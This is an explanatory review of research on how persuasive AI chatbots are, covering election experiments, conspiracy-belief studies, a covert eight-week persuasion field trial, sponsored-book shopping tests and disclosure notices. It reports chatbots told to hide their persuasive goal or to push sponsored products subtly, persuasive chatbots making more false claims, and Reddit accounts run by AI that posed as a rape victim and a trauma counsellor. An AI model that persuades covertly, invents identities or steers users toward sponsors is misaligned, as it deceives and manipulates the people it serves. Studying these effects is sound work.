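Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, estimated that this was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

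A shift on a scale may not change any votes. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier draft of the paper, a referee objects that moving from 100 to 98 concedes very little. Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share choosing Harris by 3.1 percentage points relative to the pro-Trump chatbot, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 2.2 points relative to the pro-Harris one.

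The corresponding estimates were larger in Canada, at 8.4 for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, and 9.8 for his Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre. They were also larger in Poland, at 9.5 for the liberal Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for the conservative Karol Nawrocki. The American estimates may have been smaller because few Americans still had an open mind about Trump.

The American chatbots also mobilised people who already agreed with them. After talking to the chatbot that backed their candidate, Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.4 points higher. Neither chatbot noticeably discouraged the other side's supporters from voting.

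In Canada and Poland the researchers told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. Support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after an ordinary conversation with the chatbot that favoured him, but by only 2.5 after one without facts. The restriction made no clear difference to intended votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate, but vote choice is a blunter measure than the preference scale. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who all worked on the election experiments, say in *Just the Facts* (2026) that removing facts greatly reduced persuasion in both countries.

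### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* tests the role of evidence more systematically, though only for conspiracy theories. American participants described a theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They rated their confidence again after a model argued against the theory. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

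| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI avoids evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. The model's replies still described the theory as false, but they relied on analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims. The instruction removed sources and logical argument along with specific facts, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

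A second experiment, with 903 people, compared a single message with a full conversation. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message, 14.6 after the conversation and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message kept 79% of the conversation's effect. The uncertainty range of 58% to 101% includes the two thirds that Hackenburg's team found for political messages. Participants had already written down their reasons, so one message could answer those reasons.

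The shorter conversations about conspiracies still contained 17.7 claims on average, down from 26.2. At 2.6 points per doubling of the number of claims, that reduction should weaken the effect by only about 1.5 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7. The result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the debating experiments, in which the AI lost its lead when its replies were short and slow. Still, the estimated effect was slightly larger for shorter replies than for standard ones, and Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counter-evidence may matter more than the amount.

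Conspiracy theories also suit a chatbot that relies on facts, because most of the good evidence is usually on one side. On the question of the tram line, a chatbot could argue for either side using only true statements, depending on which facts it left out.

The apparent source of the argument mattered less than its content. In an experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no significant difference between presenting the same kind of model as an AI tool and as a human expert. Credibility still had some influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct people's misconceptions about economic policy. Telling participants beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction's effect by 28%.

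### More persuasive, less accurate

In the *Science* experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than inaccurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts prompt, compared with 78% under the others. The March 2025 version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive version from August 2024.

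Hackenburg's team estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced an average shift of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had started out opposed. Conversations with these chatbots contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation. So the most persuasive chatbots made nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, and the average one made about one.

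A model that has to find 25 claims may run out of good ones, though the experiments do not establish this. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy also has exceptions. When the researchers trained open models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness barely changed.

Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, the election chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that this happened even though the models had instructions to be truthful, and they link it to imbalances in what the models "know". Two honest campaigns could therefore use the same model and mislead voters to different degrees.

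Researchers have not settled whether false claims persuade as well as true ones. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that they do. Similarly, in the debating experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also cites experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so persuasion doesn't require an accurate conclusion.

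These comparisons don't isolate the effect of truth, however, because a false claim may also be more surprising than a true one or address a different doubt. Hackenburg's team tried to test the effect directly by telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. A referee suggested that Lin and colleagues deliberately add or remove misinformation. Ideally, that experiment would keep the number and subject of the claims fixed and vary only their truth.

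Checking the accuracy of each claim would still miss arguments that leave out relevant facts. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 papers, as saying that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". The tram chatbot could give the correct cost per passenger and never mention that the line would replace three bus routes.

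### How long the effect lasts

A month after the first *Science* experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the American election experiment, about a third remained after more than a month, according to the peer review file. The effect on conspiracy beliefs may last longer, since Costello and colleagues report that in their earlier work it had not faded substantially after two months.

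In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg's team questioned 2,782 participants from the debating experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

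These figures suggest that much of the effect fades quickly and the rest slowly. If 60% of what remained disappeared every month, a shift of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.1 points after five months. The figures come from different experiments, though, so this is only a rough comparison.

Whether repeated conversations add up is an open question. Suppose someone has one conversation a month about the same issue. Each conversation adds $e$ points, and a share $k$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next. After many months, the shift just after a conversation approaches

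$$\frac{e}{1-k}.$$

With $e = 10$ and $k = 0.4$, that is about 16.7 points, falling to 6.7 before the next conversation. In this example, regular use would maintain an effect that would otherwise mostly fade. But the formula assumes that the tenth conversation adds as much as the first. By then, the chatbot may have run out of new arguments and the user may have grown tired of hearing the same ones. The debating experiments can't test this assumption, because participants who returned within a study discussed a different issue each time.

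All these studies used paid participants who had agreed to talk. Those in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). One referee worried that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Payment doesn't fully explain why people kept talking, since participants in the *Science* experiments could leave with their full fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

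## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use

A chatbot can persuade only people who are listening to it, and most experiments pay people to listen. Outside the laboratory, a person has to receive a persuasive message before they can accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, and argue that research on AI has mostly measured acceptance and ignored reception. The overall effect depends on both:

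$$\text{average shift in a population} = \text{share who receive the message} \times \text{average shift among them}$$

In a laboratory experiment, everyone receives the message, so a 10-point shift among participants is a 10-point shift overall. If only 2% of a population receives it, the same conversation moves average opinion by 0.2 points. People may not receive the message because they never open a campaign's chatbot, or because the subject never comes up with the chatbots they already use.

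### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The most direct evidence about everyday use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment by Yale political scientist Joshua Kalla. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's existing view of a particular economic policy whenever that policy came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

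Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no measure of support for the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation.

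Measured in standard deviations, the covert effect was about a tenth of the overt one. Kalla would have got the same average if one participant in eleven had received the equivalent of the overt conversation and the other ten had heard nothing about the policy, or if the policy had come up with everyone but the hidden arguments had been weak. The averages don't show which explanation is right. This matters for applying the result elsewhere, because if the policy rarely came up, a covert chatbot could have a much larger effect on a subject that people raise every day.

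Fading may account for part of the gap, since arguments from the second week had six weeks to wear off and the overt conversation came at the end. But even if only 40% of the overt effect lasted a month, roughly as in the *Science* experiments, 0.14 SD would remain, about four times the covert effect. The covert estimate of 0.034 SD is also imprecise. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly a thousand people, probably too few to distinguish that estimate from zero or from twice its size.

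Kalla's result is a poor guide to persuasion in shopping or health advice because it concerns an economic policy, which people rarely bring up with a chatbot. Someone who asks which running shoes to buy has already raised the subject, so a provider that sells shoes can try to persuade them immediately.

The effect over several years is also unclear. If 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month, the effect reaches 84% of its eventual maximum after eight weeks, and a decade of the same treatment would produce only about 0.04 SD. This assumes that users' responses to the chatbot don't change over time. Chen and colleagues expect a chatbot's influence to grow, because people who use it for longer will probably trust it more and feel closer to it.

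A small average effect is consistent with large effects on a few people. If 3% of participants had shifted by a full standard deviation and the rest had not changed, the average shift would have been 0.03 standard deviations. A lonely or unwell user could easily be among that 3%, and it would be hard to identify them in an experiment of this size.

Small average effects can also matter in large populations. About 130 million American adults have used a chatbot, and 1% of them is 1.3 million people. The gain for any one side would be smaller, because Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each participant believed, while a provider that favoured one side could convert only its opponents. If half of users were opponents, that side would gain about 650,000 people, but only if the provider controlled the chatbots that all 130 million used.

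### What a campaign pays for a conversation

Kalla's covert chatbot already had an audience, but a campaign usually has to pay for one. Chen and colleagues first tested how well chatbots persuade people whose attention they already have. In an experiment with 5,198 people, some talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, of which about 5 remained a month later. In a second experiment, on three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

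The researchers then tried to recruit people for conversations, and compared the cost with that of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |
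| YouTube advertisement, no chatbot | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot rows assume that a conversation has the full 5-point effect that remained after a month in the survey. The YouTube row assumes that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its 5 points. The researchers had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer anyone gave. If $d$ is the share that survives, the cost of persuading a voter by advertisement is

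$$\frac{\$0.05}{0.05 \times d} = \frac{\$1}{d}.$$

This is $100 at 1% and about $7 at 14%. Advertising becomes cheaper than all three chatbot methods once $d$ passes about 2%.

Chen and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions about advertising because field experiments on campaigns often find minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they did not lower their estimate for the chatbot, even though they noticed that people who arrived through Meta were less willing to engage with it than Prolific participants were. They acknowledge both assumptions. Their figures are weak evidence that chatbots persuade more cheaply than advertisements, and are just as compatible with the reverse.

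The response to the Meta advertisements is more informative. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers calculated that showing the offer to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000 of them, or 44 per 100,000. Their YouTube estimate is equivalent to 50 per 100,000 viewers with the 1% assumption, and would be 700 with the experts' median.

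"Persuaded voter" here also means only someone who changed their answer about a policy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable laboratory effects on behaviour such as signing petitions, but no correlation between those effects and the effects on attitudes. The cost per changed opinion may therefore be a poor guide to the cost per vote.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

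More recent chatbots are better at the acceptance step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. On the college-fees question, the four models in the first experiment raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points, and Grok 4 had the smallest, at 18.8.

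This was the only direct comparison with an advertisement. The researchers had planned another on the minimum wage, but because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video. The researchers instead took the advertisement's effect from their 2025 experiments and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The adjusted effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 alongside Grok 4, but had no advertisement. The evidence that chatbots are now more persuasive than campaign advertisements is reasonably good for the four older models and indirect for the other three.

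The newer chatbots also wrote more, with a median of 614 words per conversation in the first experiment. That was more than twice as many as in either of the 2025 experiments and may account for some of the improvement. But the prompt to use information, which worked best in the *Science* experiments, produced no overall gain here. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, so a campaign that copied the best prompt from one study could end up with a less persuasive chatbot.

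More than 99 in 100 people would ignore the chatbot in the Meta offer even if its conversations were more persuasive. If a conversation had one and a half times the effect that Chen and colleagues assumed in 2025, the offer would persuade about 66 people per 100,000 instead of 44.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns had chatbots text voters directly instead of inviting them to chat. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters, hoping they would feel listened to. A campaign gives such a chatbot approved material and instructions for engaging voters, and the chatbot can then hold thousands of conversations a day.

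*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), citing CBS News, reports that one campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. If everyone who replied were as persuadable as the Americans in the election experiment by Lin and colleagues, where conversations changed intended votes by roughly 3 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 50 votes for every 100,000 voters targeted.

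Even 50 may be too many, because a reply can be a single irritated word. But one campaign's figures can't represent all campaigns, and they don't show that AI is worse at texting than volunteers, who also get ignored when they text strangers. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the industry said that political texts are a limited and annoying tool and that AI won't improve them. Others expected AI to transform campaigning, partly because the chatbots record what each voter cares about. Campaigns can use those records to write later messages, and a response rate doesn't measure any influence those messages have.

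### Voters who start the conversation

Getting a voter's attention is much easier when the voter opens the chat and asks about politics. Going by Pew's survey, roughly 20 million adults consulted chatbots about the midterms, and 40% of them wanted help deciding how to vote, so about 8 million people more or less invited persuasion. If every chatbot they used had favoured the same party and changed 3% of their votes, that would have been 240,000 votes. This is about 0.1% of the adult population, though it could matter in a close race.

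Campaigns have begun trying to influence chatbots' answers, though it is still a strong assumption that all those chatbots share a slant. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) quotes Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office. Haines thinks candidates have "more control than they realize" over what chatbots tell voters about them. He has a stake in that claim, because he leads the team behind CampSight, a system the group built for this work. If he is right, a campaign could reach voters through a chatbot it doesn't run, without writing a system prompt or paying for a conversation.

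Kalla's experiment doesn't quite cover voters who ask a chatbot how to vote. Over eight weeks, his covert chatbot tried to persuade people only when one policy came up, whereas these voters raise the subject themselves and want an answer. The effect of a slanted reply on them could be closer to that of the overt conversation.

### Whether missing evidence means missing persuasion

In an essay, Tadepalli notes that AI has succeeded against expert persuaders in experiments but has had no visible effects elsewhere, and attributes the difference to attention. People in studies volunteer to read long, dense arguments, whereas a canvasser has little time to speak before someone closes the door. Simon also calls persuasiveness the easy part, and thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention.

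In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) also suspects that real-world influence is limited but puts more weight on how hard it is to measure. Using a broad definition of persuasion that includes deception and capturing attention, Linch places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, well below what the experiments alone suggest. Linch trusts a general impression of real-world effects more than the limited experimental evidence, but only with moderate confidence.

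Experiments can also understate what AI can do, because researchers usually can't let it lie freely. One experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, did allow this. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that accounts run by University of Zurich researchers posted 1,783 comments over about four months. They received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that changed their view, or about one for every 13 comments. Some accounts invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

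Linch notes that the accounts performed at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users, while OpenAI's own test had put the same model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th. The tests measured different things, since OpenAI asked contractors to rate written arguments. The Reddit result shows that AI can change minds outside a paid study, though on a forum where people had asked for arguments.

Tadepalli's strongest-looking evidence comes from the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of it. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls through a late swing. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

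Election results can reflect persuasion that no one else saw, because officials count the votes either way. But the campaigns' AI-made advertisements were public and opponents could answer them, so their failure would reveal little about private conversations. Comparing the results with polls would also catch only changes that happened after the polls. If an advertisement won someone over in September, an October poll would already count them as a Republican voter.

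Polls miss for many other reasons. If AI had gained Republicans one point and everything else had cost them five, pollsters would see a four-point error against Republicans. The midterm results count against AI advertising being able to swing an election by ten points, since a swing that large would be hard to mistake for ordinary polling error, but they can't rule out an effect of one point.

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's reports on covert influence operations run from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. In the first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence about public posts because investigators can examine who saw them, but it covers only the operations that OpenAI caught.

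Private sessions are different, because hardly anyone would notice persuasion there even if it were common. Let $P$ be the probability someone gives to large-scale AI persuasion before looking for signs of it, and let $q$ be the chance that observers would find signs if it were happening. If they find none, the probability becomes

$$\frac{P(1-q)}{P(1-q) + (1-P)}.$$

Suppose $P$ is 50%. For public posts, $q$ might be 0.9, and finding nothing lowers the probability to 9%. Finding nothing in private sessions, where $q$ might be 0.1, lowers it only to 47%. These values of $q$ are guesses, but finding nothing in private sessions should leave someone who was unsure almost as unsure as before.

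Kalla's experiment largely avoids this problem because it didn't rely on anyone noticing the persuasion. He assigned people to groups at random, so a large covert effect would have appeared as a difference in attitudes between the groups, even if no participant suspected anything and no outsider read the chats. For the policy and the eight weeks he tested, a small estimate is much stronger evidence against a large effect than a lack of scandals is. But the experiment measured the effect of covertly instructing a chatbot to persuade, so it can't show whether any company has done this with a chatbot that people use every day.

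## Whether people notice, and what disclosure changes

People rarely object to persuasion they haven't noticed. A shopper who thinks a chatbot's recommendation is impartial has little reason to ask about the products it played down. A disclosure could give the shopper a reason to ask, but experiments with different disclosures have produced very different results.

### Choosing a book

Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University made the most direct measurement of whether people notice persuasion, in the two shopping experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (April 2026). They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, which they would receive after the study. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which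 found five books at a time. The software had randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

The sponsored books came first on the search page and in one version of the chat, with their original descriptions. In three other versions, the model had instructions in its system prompt to steer people towards the sponsored books. One of these included a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In another, the model had instructions to be subtle enough to avoid suspicion. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books.

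| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Accuracy of those who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot promotes them | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot promotes them, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Chatbot promotes them subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

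The last column is the share of the books people named that were sponsored. When the chatbot promoted the sponsored books openly enough to be detected, about 34 more people in every 100 chose one than when it described all the books neutrally, but only about 12 more in every 100 noticed any bias. Those who did notice usually knew which books the chatbot was promoting, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious at all.

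With subtle promotion, people reported bias about as often as they did with neutral descriptions. One user's suspicion is therefore weak evidence. Suppose half of all shopping chatbots promote products subtly and the other half only list them first. If a user reports bias, the probability that their chatbot was promoting something is

$$\frac{14.6}{14.6 + 10.7} \approx 58\%,$$

barely above the 50% it was before.

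When the model had to be subtle, however, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 percentage points, a much larger drop than the label produced. The model wrote 29 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, compared with 67 more when it had no need to be subtle. A deployer who fears exposure may have to persuade more gently, which protects even users who notice nothing.

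The share was only 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, a difference that could easily be chance. After adjusting for the number of comparisons in the study, the researchers put the plausible range between a fall of 15.2 points and a rise of 3.8, so the label may have helped a fair amount or not at all. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the researchers tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, rather than assigning people at random between the two.

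Only 39.9% of participants noticed bias when the books were labeled as sponsored, which seems odd. Some may have seen the labels and decided that openly promoting a sponsored book isn't bias. The researchers suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. In some conversations, the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Participants could keep their book or swap it for $1. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three promoting versions, 3.2 points in the neutral chat and 1.2 in the search. In the unlabelled promoting version, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and 5 people switched the other way. The fall was just as large in the labelled version, so people probably learned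 something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels.

Because these falls were small, the researchers conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people. But participants may not have cared much which book they got. Before the debriefing, almost two thirds had preferred a dollar to their book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. People might pay more attention to a label when making a bigger decision, such as choosing a mortgage.

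### Advertising in chatbots today

Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly since the first tests in early 2026. In August, Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported that the ads were about to reach Europe. By the end of that month, annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

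GadgetBond's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in 31 European markets* (2026) includes an illustration of a labelled advertisement for an espresso machine below ChatGPT's advice on choosing a coffee machine. Google also shows advertisements in its AI-written search summaries.

These advertisers are buying a place near the answer, so their position is closer to the neutral chat in the book experiments than to the promoting versions. The 61.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to ChatGPT's current advertising. It is more useful for estimating the temptation to let sponsors influence the answers themselves, which could be worth far more to them than a place below. If the advice began to favour the brand of espresso machine advertised below it, the label on the ad would still be accurate.

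### Showing people the instructions

A much more explicit notice did better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies, varying only the notices around the chat. The chatbot always used the facts-and-evidence prompt from the *Science* experiments, which told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

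One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with an "AI generated" label before the chat and a banner repeating the label throughout. A third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added, which began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position the chatbot would argue for. The disclosure also quoted the chatbot's instructions, described its method and revealed that the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal. Participants could not dismiss either card for ten seconds.

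From before the chat to after it, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, but the researchers assigned the notices at random, so the three groups can be compared. They estimate that the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no notice, with a plausible range of 4.4 to 9.2. About half the effect remained even though participants had the chance to read the chatbot's instructions.

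The AI label, which follows the approach of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, made no meaningful difference. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but 98% of those who saw no notice also knew they had been talking to an AI.

An AI label may matter more when people would otherwise think they were talking to a person. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot, telling some it was an AI and others it was human. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and 13.8 under the human one. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left an unusually trusting group and exaggerated the difference.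 *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no such difference across conspiracy theories in general. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, or have become warier of it overall.

### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their result with the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. People learn from experience how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them. When they recognise an attempt to persuade, they can use that knowledge to question the speaker's motives and look for holes in the argument. The theory implies that a notice helps only if people learn something new from it. Someone who already knows they are talking to an AI learns nothing from an AI label, but they may not know that the AI has been instructed to change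 their mind.

Several other measurements fit the theory. People who saw the intent disclosure were more aware of the attempt to persuade them than people who saw no notice, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported arguing back more in their heads, and 15.5% of them wrote an explicit disagreement in the chat, compared with 7.1% of the no-notice group. They were not noticeably angrier, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer, so the weaker persuasion did not come from people giving up on the chat.

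These measurements don't prove that recognition caused the resistance. The researchers asked about arguing back only after measuring attitudes, and someone who hadn't changed their mind might remember having argued more. Even without a notice, average awareness of persuasion was 4.6 out of 7, so many people already suspected they were being persuaded. Perhaps knowing for certain, and in advance, helps people resist more than a suspicion that grows during the chat. Or people may have reacted to learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal.

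### Why the results differ

The intent disclosure worked much better than the label in the bookshop. This result seems to conflict with the work of Costello and colleagues, where telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably make it less persuasive against their conspiracy theories. Nautilus reports that participants seemed to trust the information whatever the chatbot's intentions. The table compares how much of the persuasive effect each notice removed.

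| Experiment | What people learned | Effect without the notice | Share removed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | Which books were sponsored, and that the chatbot would promote some | 34.4 points | 17% | −11% to 44% |
| Costello and colleagues | That the AI would try to change their mind | 10.9 points | 17% | roughly −25% to 60% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's goal, position, method and instructions, including the order to hide its goal | 12.6 points | 54% | 35% to 73% |

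A negative share means the notice made persuasion stronger. For the books, the effect is the difference between the promoting chat and the neutral one. The range for conspiracy theories is a rough estimate based on the smallest difference that experiment could reliably detect. None of the ranges allow for uncertainty in the original effect.

All three ranges include 40%, so the experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Part of the apparent disagreement comes from calling one result significant and the other two not. But the best estimates are far apart, and there are several plausible reasons for a real difference.

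One difference is the task. A shopper with five suitable books to choose from loses little by taking the sponsored one, and sponsorship is no evidence that a book is bad. A one-sided chatbot discussing a policy has usually left out good arguments, so it is worth looking for them. A suspicious person may look hard for flaws in an AI's case against a conspiracy theory and find few, because the evidence mostly supports that case.

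However, strong evidence also supported the chatbot's position in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, yet warning participants that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its effect by 28%. But that warning was about hostility to people like the participant, and someone can want to change a person's mind without being hostile to them.

Prior attitudes are a less promising explanation. If notices worked mainly by helping people defend a view they already held, they should have worked well for the conspiracy believers, who had written down their theory and their reasons for it. The shoppers probably had no view about most of the books, which would fit this explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the intent disclosure affected opponents and supporters of a policy differently, but they tested this only for anger and arguing back, not for attitude change.

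The wording also differed. Conspiracy believers may have learned little from a warning that the AI would try to change their minds, since the AI began arguing against their theory straight away. The shoppers learned that the chatbot would promote certain books, but not that it had instructions to make them sound "significantly more attractive". Only the participants in the policy experiment saw the chatbot's instructions and learned that it had been told to hide its goal. The gym's customers might distrust its chatbot more if they read that it must sell annual contracts without admitting this than if they saw "Sponsored" beside the price.

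The data help distinguish between some of these explanations. Both notices in the policy experiment were prominent and appeared in the same place, so the difference came from the extra content of the intent disclosure, not from the presence of a warning. The chatbot could not have responded to the notice, because its software never received that information. In the bookshop, the model used almost the same persuasive techniques with and without the labels, so it wasn't offsetting the labels with stronger persuasion.

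But the intent disclosure combined the goal, the method, the order to hide the goal and the quoted instructions, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Comparing the three experiments can't show this either, because they differ in task, wording and prior attitudes. A better test would swap the notices, showing shoppers the full instructions and giving people in the policy chats only one sentence about the chatbot's aim.

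### Limits of disclosure

Each participant in the policy experiment saw the notice once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that its effect may weaken as people get used to it, and anyone who has clicked through a few hundred cookie banners will find that easy to believe. Even with the ten-second delay, only 79.1% of those who saw the intent disclosure remembered it correctly at the end. The researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in, assuming it did nothing for anyone else. If only one user in five took it in, the average reduction would be

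$$0.2 \times 8.6 \approx 1.7 \text{ points.}$$

However, a notice could discourage people from starting the conversation. The experiment could hardly measure this because its participants were paid to take part.

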